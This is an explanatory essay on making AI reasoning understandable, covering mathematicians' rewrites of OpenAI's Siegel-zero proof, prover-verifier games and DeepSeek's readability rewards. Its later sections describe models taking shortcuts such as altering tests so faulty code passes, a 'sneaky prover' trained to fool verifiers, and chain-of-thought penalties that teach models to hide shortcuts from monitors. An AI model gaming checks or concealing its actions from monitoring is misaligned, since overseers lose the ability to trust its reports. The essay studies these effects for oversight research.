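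The most direct comparison between AI judges and human learning comes from another trial of Michie's criterion. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, taught people to choose the best first test for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. A good test splits the suspects as evenly as possible. The researchers scored each choice by the information it would provide:

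H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

where p is the share of suspects in the smaller group. With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four scores 1, while one that splits them two and six scores about 0.81.

A team of language models wrote explanations of this strategy, and human experts checked them for mistakes. AI judges rated the team's explanations above those from a single model and above the handmade ones from earlier experiments, including those that had taught people to win the Island Game in two moves.

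Of the trial's 144 participants, 40 learned from examples with feedback, 62 also read the AI-written explanations, and 42 instead read short explanations by experts. The three groups did not differ reliably on circuits, or on two similar problems about water pipes and ordered lists. Among people who had started well, the experts' explanations did help with circuits, but the AI-written ones did not. This finding came from a search through subgroups, so it needs repeating.

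Ai and colleagues suspect that the AI-written explanations were too long and complicated for the task. Their judges' criteria included depth and level of detail, but did not penalise an explanation that took more effort to follow than the problem took to solve. Stricter instructions might fix that fault, but the researchers discovered it only because they had also tested people. Anyone who wants to use an AI judge for a new kind of explanation could give a few dozen examples to both the judge and intended readers, then check whether the ones the judge prefers are the ones people learn from.

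## How people and AI systems make a machine's result understandable

When a machine produces a result that nobody can follow, somebody has to explain it afterwards. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 papers by an internal model, leaving mathematicians a great deal to explain. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, says the papers contain some tremendous ideas but are "atrociously written". Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, says mathematicians normally expect anyone who proves a theorem to at least explain what they did, and to say which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. She thinks OpenAI didn't bother. Later that month, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited everyone from students to professors to help rewrite the papers.

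Digesting a proof can involve finding the main idea, shortening the argument, connecting it to what people already know, checking the new version and teaching it. For example, at least nine mathematicians had reworked one of OpenAI's papers, a proof that Siegel zeros do not exist, by the end of November.

### A number that would be both too big and too small

Siegel zeros concern how evenly the primes split into two types. In the simplest case, a prime's type is its remainder when divided by 4. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 (as 5, 13 and 17 do) or 3 (as 3, 7 and 11 do), and in the long run the two types are about equally common. For other divisors q, a rule called χ similarly assigns each prime +1 or −1, except for the few primes that divide q.

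A Siegel zero would be a number β, extremely close to 1, at which a certain function built from χ equals zero. If there were one, nearly all the primes over a very long stretch would be of type −1. Mathematicians had never managed to rule this out. OpenAI's theorem does so by showing that

(1 − β) log q ≥ c

where c is a positive number that stays the same for every q.

The original proof is nine pages long. It assumes that a Siegel zero exists and constructs a nonzero whole number that would have to be both fairly small and divisible by high powers of a great many primes. This is impossible for the same reason that no positive whole number below 1,000 is divisible by 3, 5, 7 and 11. The smallest positive number divisible by all four is 1,155.

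The divisibility comes from what happens when you raise a number of the form u + v√d to the power p, where p is a prime. If p is of type −1, the answer differs from u − v√d by a multiple of p. When d is 2, for example, both 3 and 5 are of type −1, and

(1 + √2)³ − (1 − √2) = 6 + 6√2

(1 + √2)⁵ − (1 − √2) = 40 + 30√2

The first answer is a multiple of 3 and the second is a multiple of 5.

The proof fills a huge square table with products of powers of numbers like these and takes the table's determinant, a single number calculated from all the entries. For each large enough prime of type −1, you can replace rows with rows divisible by powers of that prime without changing the determinant. The determinant must therefore be divisible by all those powers, which makes it large. But the entries are not very big, which limits how large the determinant can be.

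Banks (2026), in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist*, sets out the comparison. If every prime up to M were of type −1, then apart from some smaller terms we would need both

L ≥ S log M  and  L ≤ (13/16) S log M

Here L measures the size of the determinant on a logarithmic scale, and S is the sum of some of the exponents in the table. The two conditions contradict each other. A Siegel zero would make nearly all primes type −1, not every prime, but the gap between 13/16 and 1 is wide enough for that to suffice.

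### From nine pages to nineteen

Banks dated his account 11 October, ten days after the date on OpenAI's manuscript. He studied the manuscript and used Claude to produce a report on it and an expanded draft of the proof. He then went through the draft line by line, rewriting proofs and changing notation to make it easier to understand. He takes responsibility for every line and claims no credit for the ideas.

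His version is 19 pages long, about twice the length of the original, because OpenAI's proof was so terse that he first had to put steps back in. He also added a diagram of which results depend on which and an outline that divides the argument into four ingredients. The outline shows that the proof uses the supposed Siegel zero at only one point, in a classical inequality by which such a zero would make most primes type −1. The rest of the argument holds whether or not Siegel zeros exist.

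It is hard to tell how much of this structure came from Claude. Idrissi, who uses language models a lot for research, writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that they are poor at choosing what to emphasise, spending several paragraphs on elementary details and mentioning the key point only in a turn of phrase. If this is typical, a person may still have to pick out the main idea even when a model can fill in every missing step. Granville divided the work in much this way in *Consequences of "No Siegel zeros"* (2026). He used Claude for technical details and says that all the ideas came from people or the existing literature.

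In *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros*, Kerr (2026) started from a draft of Banks's account and, with help from ChatGPT, removed the determinant. Kerr's proof uses the pigeonhole principle, by which two letters must share a pigeonhole if there are more letters than pigeonholes. The letters here are polynomials with fairly small coefficients. The pigeonholes are the possible lists of remainders when you evaluate a polynomial at certain points and divide the results by a huge number P, a product of powers of primes of type −1.

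If most primes were of type −1, there would be more polynomials than lists. Two different polynomials would then leave the same remainders, so their difference would be a multiple of P at each of those points. But the coefficients are small enough that none of these values can be larger than P/2, so they must all be 0. David Masser proved in 1981 that a nonzero polynomial of this degree can't be 0 at so many points of this kind.

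This argument is much easier to summarise than the one with the determinant, partly because it uses Masser's theorem in place of a step that Banks proves in full with only linear algebra and the geometry of convex shapes. A reader who knows Masser's theorem will probably prefer Kerr's version. Other readers will find some of the difficulty in another paper instead. This is the weakness of measuring comprehensibility by how long a proof is when it can cite a shared library of theorems.

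Guo (2026) reduced what readers need to know to follow *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros*. The proof uses polynomials, sums, ordinary integrals and arithmetic with remainders, and avoids complex analysis, the usual tool for studying such zeros. Guo also names the earlier paper behind each borrowed step.

Guo's paper is useful because more people can follow it. It wasn't needed to settle whether Siegel zeros exist, since, as Guo points out, another OpenAI theorem from the same release already implied a stronger inequality.

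### What was new in the proof

Banks recognised the determinant argument as a kind familiar from transcendence theory, the study of numbers such as π that are not roots of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Kimura (2026), in *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000*, found a closer precedent from 1982, when David Cantor and Ernst Straus also compared the largest possible size of a determinant with the powers of primes that must divide it, and used the same fact about p-th powers. They were simplifying a proof about a quite different problem. According to Kimura, OpenAI's proof differs by using only the primes of type −1, which a Siegel zero would make plentiful.

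Huiberts expects whoever proves a theorem to provide this kind of statement. It makes the proof much less mysterious to a mathematician who knows the 1982 paper, and it gives readers who don't know that paper a shorter text to read first.

Granville's version goes further and changes what the main result is about. Give each prime p the weight (log p)/p, so that the weights of all the primes up to x add up to about log x. Granville proves that the primes of type −1 have a total weight of at most

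½ log x + ¼ log |d| + log log x + a constant

where |d| plays the part of q. If x is the tenth power of |d|, for instance, the first two terms come to 5.25 log |d|, while all the primes together have a weight of about 10 log |d|. The primes of type −1 can therefore have at most about 52.5% of the total, apart from the smaller terms. An old idea of Atle Selberg's gives a similar limit of about 55% for type +1. Neither type can take much more than half, so over a long enough range they must be roughly equal.

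OpenAI's argument started from the assumption that there were worse and worse Siegel zeros and reached a contradiction. Granville's inequality is a direct statement about primes that makes Siegel zeros impossible. It doesn't mention zeros, and it would be easier to remember and use elsewhere. Granville credits developments of OpenAI's idea by Ben Green and two others, who were influenced by the papers of Banks, Kerr and Barreto.

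Tao also posted a sketch of the proof on 19 October. Guo recommends it as an exposition of the polynomial method, the general approach behind these arguments. The method studies a set of points through the polynomials that are zero at every point in the set.

### Checking a new version against the old one

Rewriting a proof can introduce mistakes. Banks says that a result this important needs independent scrutiny, and that he wrote his paper to make that scrutiny as easy as possible.

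Kimura took the central inequalities unchanged from the Lean code OpenAI had published for its proof, and added about 7,400 lines of Lean, mainly to replace the unspecified c with an actual number. Two independent checkers accepted the result. The main theorems therefore don't depend on whether the text of OpenAI's paper is correct.

The code and the paper prove one step in different ways, as happened with the Navier–Stokes proof. Kimura identifies the step and describes both arguments, so readers at least know which one Lean has checked.

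The versions also differ in how strong a result they give, and a larger value of c is stronger.

| Version | Main change | What it shows about (1 − β) log q |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | At least some positive number, not calculated |
| Banks | Writes out every step | At least 0.003 |
| Kimura | Gives actual numbers and checks them in Lean | At least 0.00058, rising to about 0.01 for enormous q |
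| Guo | Uses only elementary methods | More than 0.01 |
| Granville | Restates the result as a limit on primes | At least a number close to 1, for very large q |

In this case the clearer versions were at least as strong. Granville calls his "more precise and arguably easier". The two improvements probably have the same cause, since someone who knows what each step is for can see where it is wasteful.

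Granville wrote his paper to prepare for a course on analytic number theory he was about to teach, and shared it with colleagues "in the same predicament". All the judgements of clarity so far come from experts writing for other experts, so a course would be a better test of clarity. Students who have understood the argument should be able to solve a problem not in the notes. If two classes learned from different versions, comparing their results might also show whether Kerr's shortcut or Banks's full account is easier to learn from.

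### Tao's tenth discriminant challenge

The day after posting his sketch, Tao set a challenge intended to use AI to increase human understanding instead of replacing it (Tao, 2026, *An experimental AI-math challenge*). He chose a problem whose answer mathematicians already knew.

Ordinary whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this can fail if you include the square root of a negative number. With √−5, for example,

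6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

and none of these factors breaks down any further. Gauss knew of nine values of d for which √−d gives a number system with unique factorisation: 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163. He believed there were no others. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved that there could be at most one more, but their argument didn't limit how large it might be. Kurt Heegner finally ruled out a tenth value in 1952, using a different method.

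A very large tenth value d would produce a Siegel zero, with 1 − β roughly equal to 1/√d. Under the new theorem, 1 − β must be at least c/log d, which is much bigger than 1/√d when d is large. Every proof that Siegel zeros do not exist should therefore give an upper limit on d without using Heegner's method. Tao asked people to use AI tools to calculate the best limit they could get from each version of the proof.

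The calculation is tedious for a person, but it gives a common measure of the different versions' strength, which could show the advantages of each way of arranging the argument. Tao also hoped that trying to lower the limit might lead to new arguments. If the limit were low enough for a computer to check all the smaller values, the result would be a new solution to Gauss's problem, perhaps one that people could write up well in Lean.

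Kimura's paper achieves much of this. It proves in Lean that the class number, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails, is more than 100 for any d above about 2.85 trillion. A tenth value of d with class number 1 would therefore have to be below that limit. Dorian Goldfeld's original limit from 1976 was e⁷⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 3,000 digits, and Joseph Oesterlé later reduced it to e⁵⁵, which has 24 digits.

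Kimura then used a computer search and existing tables to find every system of this kind with a class number up to 2,000. There are 16,453,493 of them. The previous complete list that didn't assume an unproved hypothesis stopped at class number 100. The new list includes the nine values that Gauss knew, so the paper also gives a new solution to his problem. The paper doesn't fully meet Tao's hope for a Lean proof, because nobody has formally verified the search program or the tables.

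However, the challenge was meant to compare versions, and a good limit from one version doesn't do that. A low limit also wouldn't show that people find a version clear, because an AI tool could tighten every constant in a proof without making the proof easier to follow.

### Why some results take longer

In November, Tao ranked three AI-assisted results by how digested they were. All three had Lean proofs, so the ranking did not reflect how certain they were. It was one expert's first impression, but he gave his reasons.

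The most digested result was a proof that an ideal fluid without friction can develop a singularity in finite time. The three mathematicians responsible had already written it up with a lot of help from AI. The second most digested was the same result for fluids with friction, the Navier–Stokes case. Its paper still needed professional writing, according to Tao, but the strategy was clear because it followed a route that experts had expected. In this approach, a computer finds an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, and further estimates then prove that an exact solution exists nearby.

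The Riemann proof came last, and readers had to extract its strategy from the Lean code. On a first look, the proof seemed to need advanced geometry and the full power of the Langlands program, a vast network of ideas connecting number theory with symmetry. Tao expected extracting the strategy to take some time, but he thought it would help that people could ask Alpöge questions.

The proof about Siegel zeros was much easier to understand. It was nine pages long, OpenAI had written it in ordinary mathematical prose, and it used tools that many number theorists already knew. Experts also made quick progress with OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros in part of the region where the full hypothesis does. Less than two weeks after that proof's release, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had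 worked through it, which they had not done with other recent AI proofs. The proof needed no new concepts, and some of its techniques came from Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, who were among the people studying it.

These cases suggest that familiar ideas and a readable first draft matter a lot, but they don't show how much each contributes, because the Siegel proof was short, readable and fairly familiar, while the Riemann proof was none of these. Many of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code, so researchers could give some mathematicians only the paper and others only the code, then measure how long each group took to explain the main idea.

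A problem's fame probably also affects whether people explain its solution. Siegel zeros were one of the central problems in number theory, and nine people worked on explaining one short paper about them. The same release contained hundreds of other papers, most about less famous problems. Idrissi points out that somebody has to find, connect and explain the useful results, and needs time and recognition to do so. The academic credit that Sanderson wants for good explanations would provide some of that recognition. Calegari similarly thinks mathematicians should focus on how they hire, publish and train students, since they have much more control over those things than over AI companies.

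### Learning from a machine that has written nothing

A chess program gives people even less to start from than a Lean file does. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it chooses moves without writing any reasons. In 2025, Schut and colleagues reported an attempt to extract ideas from its activations and teach them to grandmasters.

Researchers looked for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that seemed to be missing from human games and that another network could learn from examples. For each one, they picked out chess positions in which the pattern was especially strong. These positions served as the explanation, so nobody had to name the idea first.

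Four chess grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some positions by themselves. They then studied positions with AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions that used the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

This is encouraging because the players were among the best in the world and had presumably learned most of what human games could teach them. But there were only four of them and no comparison group, so the improvement might have come partly from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. A stricter test would show other grandmasters the same number of AlphaZero's moves, chosen at random instead of to illustrate one idea. Even if the method passed that test, it might not help ordinary players, who know far less chess and might need somebody to explain the idea in words.

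## What happens when models are trained to be readable

Several mathematicians spent weeks making one nine-page proof by an OpenAI model easier to understand. Much of that work might be unnecessary if developers trained models to reason clearly, by rewarding clear writing as well as right answers. Experiments since 2024 suggest that this partly works, but it can make a model less accurate, and some rewards can train a model to leave things out.

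### A game between provers and a verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though the answers were usually right. People checking the solutions became slower and less accurate. The decline was worst on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

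To prevent this, they used a prover–verifier game, an idea from a 2021 paper by Anil and colleagues. A large model, the prover, writes solutions. A much smaller model, the verifier, reads each solution and scores how likely it is to be correct. The verifier stands in for a person checking the work of a more capable system.

The prover plays one of two roles, chosen at random. The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, while the sneaky prover earns one for incorrect solutions that do. The verifier earns a reward for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Without a sneaky prover, the verifier might learn to accept any solution that looked tidy.

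Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns from a mixture of right and wrong solutions. In the first round these come from the untrained prover, and later rounds add solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises both roles against this verifier, which no longer changes. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones.

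Both models then return to their original weights for the next round. The only change is that the verifier's training examples now include the tricks that fooled the last verifier.

The reward that worked best depends on V′, which is how far the verifier's score for a solution is above the average for a batch of attempts at the same problem:

reward = +V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution suits the role  
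reward = −V′ if V′ > 0 and it does not  
reward = −1 if V′ ≤ 0

When the verifier scores a solution 2 points above average, the helpful prover gets +2 if the solution is right and −2 if it is wrong, and the sneaky prover gets the reverse. A solution that scores below average gets −1 in either role, even if it is correct and comes from the helpful prover. The prover therefore has to give up a reliable method if the verifier can't follow it.

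The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot. In an early round, it answered a question about selling lemonade with a ramble about the seller's relatives. Two rounds later, it had to work out how much two flatmates would each pay to paint 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. It set out every step neatly but wrote that 1,150 ÷ 400 is 3.25, rounded this up to four gallons and concluded that each would pay $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need three gallons and should pay $75 each.

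The verifier had to be the right size, and one with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. With a ten-thousandth, the prover wrote degenerate text, including a solution with repeated promises to "define some useful concepts". A verifier as large as the prover didn't get harder to fool, and the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover of the same size can predict the verifier's mistakes too easily, though they did not tune the training for each size.

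### What the checkers could do in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 paid checkers 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. Half of the solutions each checker saw from each stage of training were correct, so guessing would give a score of about 50%.

As the game went on, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the ones the model had written before any of this training, and many more of them were correct. The model still got fewer answers right than the one trained only for correctness.

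Kirchner and colleagues call the property they measured "legibility", but the checkers had to use what they read to find mistakes, which is closer to comprehensibility. Nobody asked the checkers to solve a similar problem afterwards, so they may have got better at checking the arithmetic without learning anything about the method.

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model helped people. But the problems were easy enough for most adults to solve unaided, and in other studies an AI judge's preferences have not matched what people learn from. The result might not carry over to a proof that neither the person nor the verifier could have found.

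The evidence that the sneaky prover also got better at fooling people is weaker. It comes from a pilot study with ten checkers, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected their scores. In another part of the pilot, the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. That training generally made the verifiers harder to fool but did not clearly help people judge the solutions.

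### The legibility cost

The accuracy that a model gives up so that others can check its work is its legibility cost (Kirchner and colleagues call it a "legibility tax"):

legibility cost = accuracy when trained only for correctness − accuracy when trained to be checkable

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies in the OpenAI experiment at about 80% and 60%, a drop of 20 percentage points, which is large for grade-school maths. A hospital or a bank might still prefer the less accurate model if its staff reliably caught enough of the extra mistakes. But the checkers' scores came from a test in which half of the solutions were wrong, and people who know that most solutions are right may check less carefully.

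The figure may also overstate how much accuracy a model loses by being readable. The prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text, without separate space for rough work. Most people would make more mistakes too if they had to write the final version of a calculation while still working it out. Kirchner and colleagues point this out, and suggest that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite the solution for readers.

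### Keeping R1 to one language

DeepSeek wanted something simpler, which was to stop its model from switching between English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on how it trained R1, describes a reward for language consistency:

language reward = words in the intended language / all words

DeepSeek calculated the share of words in a chain of thought that were in the intended language and added it directly to the reward for a correct answer. If the chain of thought was supposed to be in English and 900 of its 1,000 words were English, it would earn 0.9.

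The language reward can matter more than its size suggests, because DeepSeek's training compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question:

A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r is an attempt's total reward, and A determines how much the training strengthens or weakens what the model did. Suppose there are only two attempts, both correct, one entirely in English and the other 90% in English. If a correct answer is worth 1, their rewards are 2 and 1.9, so A is +1 for the first and −1 for the second. A would have the same values if both attempts were entirely in English and only the first were correct. On questions the model always gets right, language may be almost the only thing the training can still change.

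DeepSeek tested the reward on a model with 7 billion parameters, which did about as well in mathematics as it did without the reward and slightly worse in coding. This can't be compared directly with the 20-point loss in OpenAI's experiment, because DeepSeek's reward required much less. A chain full of "disclaim" and "illusions" would get full marks for language, and so would one in which "scoreboard" had come to mean a monitor.

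Besides the reward, two other steps helped make R1 readable. DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples written in a conversational style, with short paragraphs. Later, it collected about 600,000 correct chains of thought for further training and threw out those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Nobody has measured how much each step contributed, and the dispute over why chains of thought become illegible is partly about how much steps like these matter.

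Rewarding a model for reasoning in one language is fairly safe for faithfulness, because the model can describe what it is doing as fully in English as in a mixture of English and Chinese. A reward that depends on what the text says is riskier. DeepSeek judged only the final summary when it rewarded helpfulness, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but in the same training run it judged the reasoning as well when it rewarded harmlessness. A model could earn the harmlessness reward either by having no harmful plans or by not writing them down.

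### How a penalty can hide what it was meant to stop

Suppose a model can earn a reward of 1 by taking a shortcut, such as changing a test so that its faulty program passes. If it tries to solve the problem properly, it succeeds half the time and earns 0.5 on average. The developers see shortcuts mentioned in its chain of thought, so they subtract 0.2 from the reward whenever the text mentions one.

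| What the model does | Average reward with a penalty of 0.2 | Average reward with a penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem properly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

With the higher penalty, honest work earns more reward than a shortcut the model mentions, but a shortcut it doesn't mention still earns the most. No penalty on the text alone can change this. The developers would have to detect the shortcut in the program itself and stop rewarding it. Training can teach the model to hide the shortcut even if the model never intends to deceive. If some of its attempts happen to use the shortcut without mentioning it, those attempts earn more reward, and training makes them more common.

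Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, judging by how often words about them appeared, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

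Features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, so the model probably took more shortcuts overall. If shortcuts increased by the same proportion, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Someone who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

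Google also looked at a comparable run in which training no longer had access to the model's reasoning. Words about shortcuts stayed roughly as common throughout that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The effect is in the direction the toy example predicts, but its size could be quite different elsewhere, because both figures for silent shortcuts come from one small run that was not part of any released model.

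Pressure on the text can have this effect even when nobody penalises particular words. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from writing very differently from how it wrote before training. With the penalty, the model learned to cheat while its chain of thought described a genuine attempt to solve the problem, probably because the original model would have written about solving the problem and similar text kept the penalty low.

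A KL penalty is a standard way to stop text from becoming garbled, and DeepSeek and Kirchner and colleagues both used a small one. The penalty may help keep a chain of thought in recognisable English while weakening its connection to what the model does, and a reader would notice only the first effect.

Models can't always leave out what a penalty discourages. If a model needs to write down an intermediate result to reach the answer, omitting it would make the answer worse, so training would tend to restore it. But a model can decide on a shortcut with very little written reasoning, and newer models can do more reasoning without writing anything. The parts of a chain of thought that matter most for monitoring may therefore be among the easiest for training to remove.

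### Leaving the working alone and explaining it separately

The alternative is to let a model write its working in any form and train a second model to explain the result. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this partly because they feared that pressure on a chain of thought could teach a model to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee built a version of it. They trained a solver, based on a small Llama model, solely for correct answers to grade-school maths problems, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them. The translator also had a sneaky role, in which it saw the right answer and had to argue convincingly for a wrong one.

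| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with a separate translator | 56.9% |
| One model in the ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

Using a translator almost eliminated the accuracy lost to legibility, because the translator's answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time. The comparison with the ordinary game is less impressive than it looks, because the prover in that game had no space for rough work before it wrote its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have been another main cause of its low score. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, which might help readers, but they did not test whether people find more mistakes in them.

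The solver was wrong 43% of the time here, and translating wrong solutions takes special care. In Kim and Lee's mathematical version of the game, the translator should make even a wrong answer as convincing as possible and leave the verifier to reject it. In their experiments, they changed the reward to penalize especially convincing translations of wrong answers. For a human reader, the best translation of a wrong solution makes the mistake easy to see.

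Each arrangement gives readers something different.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Benefit for readers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only correct answers | No legibility cost | The working is under no pressure to look good | People may not be able to follow it |
| Also reward readable working | Much lower in OpenAI's game, slightly lower in coding for DeepSeek | One text both solves the problem and explains it | The model may leave out what it did |
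| Leave the working alone and train a translator | Almost unchanged in Kim and Lee's test | A readable explanation, with the original working available to investigators | The explanation may describe a different method |

The translator should probably be a separate model, or at least have separate weights. If one model writes both the working and the explanation, training it to improve the explanation can also change the working. Kirchner and colleagues may have seen a similar effect. They used the same model, with different instructions, as both the helpful and the sneaky prover. In the helpful role it became less accurate towards the end of each round, perhaps because of what it was learning in the sneaky role.

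### Checking that the explanation is faithful

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the solver's answer. This standard is much weaker than requiring the translation to match the process that produced the answer. If the solver worked out 17 × 24 as 425 − 17, a translator could write "240 + 168 = 408" and pass. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 would also pass.

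A stricter test would change the solver's working and check whether the explanation changed with it. Researchers could replace 425 with 415 in the solver's text, let the solver finish, and give the resulting text to the translator. If the solver answers 398, a faithful explanation should include the false step 17 × 25 = 415. If the translator instead writes "240 + 158 = 398", it has invented a calculation to fit the answer. Kim and Lee's test would accept both explanations, because both end in 398.

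The same experiment can reveal a problem with the working. If the solver still answers 408 after someone has changed 425 to 415, it may have corrected the error, or it may not have used that line. The researchers would have to look at what it wrote next to tell which. An accurate translation of a line that the solver did not use would not explain how it got the answer.

Researchers could also test whether the explanation helps people predict the solver's answers to new questions. The false step 17 × 25 = 415 would help them predict its answer to 17 × 26 if the solver repeats the mistake, but "240 + 158" would not.

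Neither check would catch a shortcut that the solver took without writing about it, since the translator can't pass on what isn't in the text. To find those shortcuts, investigators need other evidence, such as the finished program, a record of which files the model changed, or the model's activations. Google could count silent shortcuts only because it had a way to recognise shortcuts that the model didn't mention.

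Developers can use the results of these checks to train the translator, but they should keep some checks out of training in case it learns to pass only the ones it has practised. Using the results to train the solver as well would be a mistake. Rewarding the solver for working that is easy to translate would put pressure on that working again, and the easiest text to translate might leave out the awkward parts.

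## Whether comprehensibility should be a standard of its own

Making a machine's reasoning understandable requires giving up some of a model's accuracy, using a second model to write explanations, or taking weeks of a mathematician's time. People could reasonably decide against it if comprehensibility were the same as correctness, or if it were different but they didn't need it. It is fairly easy to show that the two are different, but harder to settle whether people need both, which depends on how they will use the result.

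### Two standards or one

The argument that they are different has three premises:

1. Two standards are different if something can meet each of them while failing the other.
2. Some correct reasoning is incomprehensible.
3. Some comprehensible reasoning is incorrect.

If all three are true, neither standard can stand in for the other.

The first premise is close to a definition. It allows for standards that are different but usually go together, as correctness and comprehensibility did in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede point out that ordinary written proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes and that no machine can check them directly. Mathematicians had to understand these proofs to check them, so it was easy to treat the two standards as one until programs like Lean could check a proof without anyone having to understand it.

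The Riemann proof supports the second premise, since nobody yet understands why it works. People may well understand it eventually, but whether reasoning is comprehensible depends on the reader, who may have to act on it now. Even if every correct proof became clear after a century, it would be correct but not comprehensible until then.

The third premise needs more care. An invalid step doesn't lead to its conclusion, so nobody can grasp why it would. A clearly stated fallacy is therefore legible and perhaps persuasive, but not strictly comprehensible. A better example is valid reasoning from a false starting point. Someone who believes that 17 × 25 is 415 can explain why 17 × 24 must then be 398, and a listener can work out that 17 × 26 must be 432.

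Medicine has a more serious example. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A student could grasp this theory in a minute and apply it to the next patient, but clinical trials eventually showed it was false.

The argument shows that comprehensibility is a different standard from correctness, but not that we should demand it. Having an even number of lines is also a different standard from correctness, and nobody demands that of a proof. The case for demanding comprehensibility has to come from what people can do with reasoning they can follow.

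### What people can do when they understand

People who can follow a model's reasoning can find errors that a test of accuracy would miss. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Patients with asthma in the data did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home could have sent home some of the people in most danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that let people see and change how asthma affected its ratings.

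The philosopher Alex London, who opposes a general demand for explainable medical AI, thinks the network made no mistake, because it correctly estimated who was likely to die given the usual care. The hospital wanted to know who would be in danger without that care. London concludes that people should be clear about which question their data can answer. That seems right, but somebody has to notice that there are two questions, which is much easier if they can see how the model uses asthma in its predictions. Understanding the model helps people here to choose the aim as well as correct the error.

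People also need some understanding to take responsibility for a decision. A doctor who can say only "the program recommended it" has given the patient nothing to weigh against the side effects. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, expect this to become a common problem. They argue that once AI systems are more accurate than doctors, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to align their verdicts with the AI's, although they may not be able to understand how the AI reached its verdicts. That duty is hard to combine with medicine in which patients are supposed to share in decisions.

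Finally, people who understand a result can extend it. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis says that one of his two best theorems was "shockingly easy to prove". The hard part was sensing that there ought to be such a theorem, and then finding definitions that made it easy to state. He never submitted the paper to a journal, but other mathematicians used its language in a 700-page book, and one of the definitions was essential when Bessis later solved a well-known problem in his field. A certificate that the theorem was true would have left out the part that turned out to be most useful.

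### The case for tested reliability

London argued in 2019 that medicine already does well without the kind of understanding that critics demand of AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for about half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors were right to use these drugs because they had good evidence that the drugs helped. A randomised trial, which uses chance to decide who gets a treatment, can provide such evidence even if nobody knows the mechanism.

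London argues that a theory people understand can be dangerous, because they may trust it before anyone has tested it. His examples include radical mastectomy and a trial that gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, to try to prevent it. The researchers stopped the trial early because lung cancer was more common among the people taking the supplements. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, though their developers usually have some theory of why they should work.

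Doctors can't always explain their decisions either. They often have to judge how a patient's age or other illnesses should change a treatment, and the experience behind that judgement may be as hard to inspect as a neural network. If a program is more accurate than a simpler alternative in a fair comparison, London thinks a blanket preference for the simpler one is a "lethal prejudice" unless there is good reason to expect a benefit that makes up for the lost accuracy.

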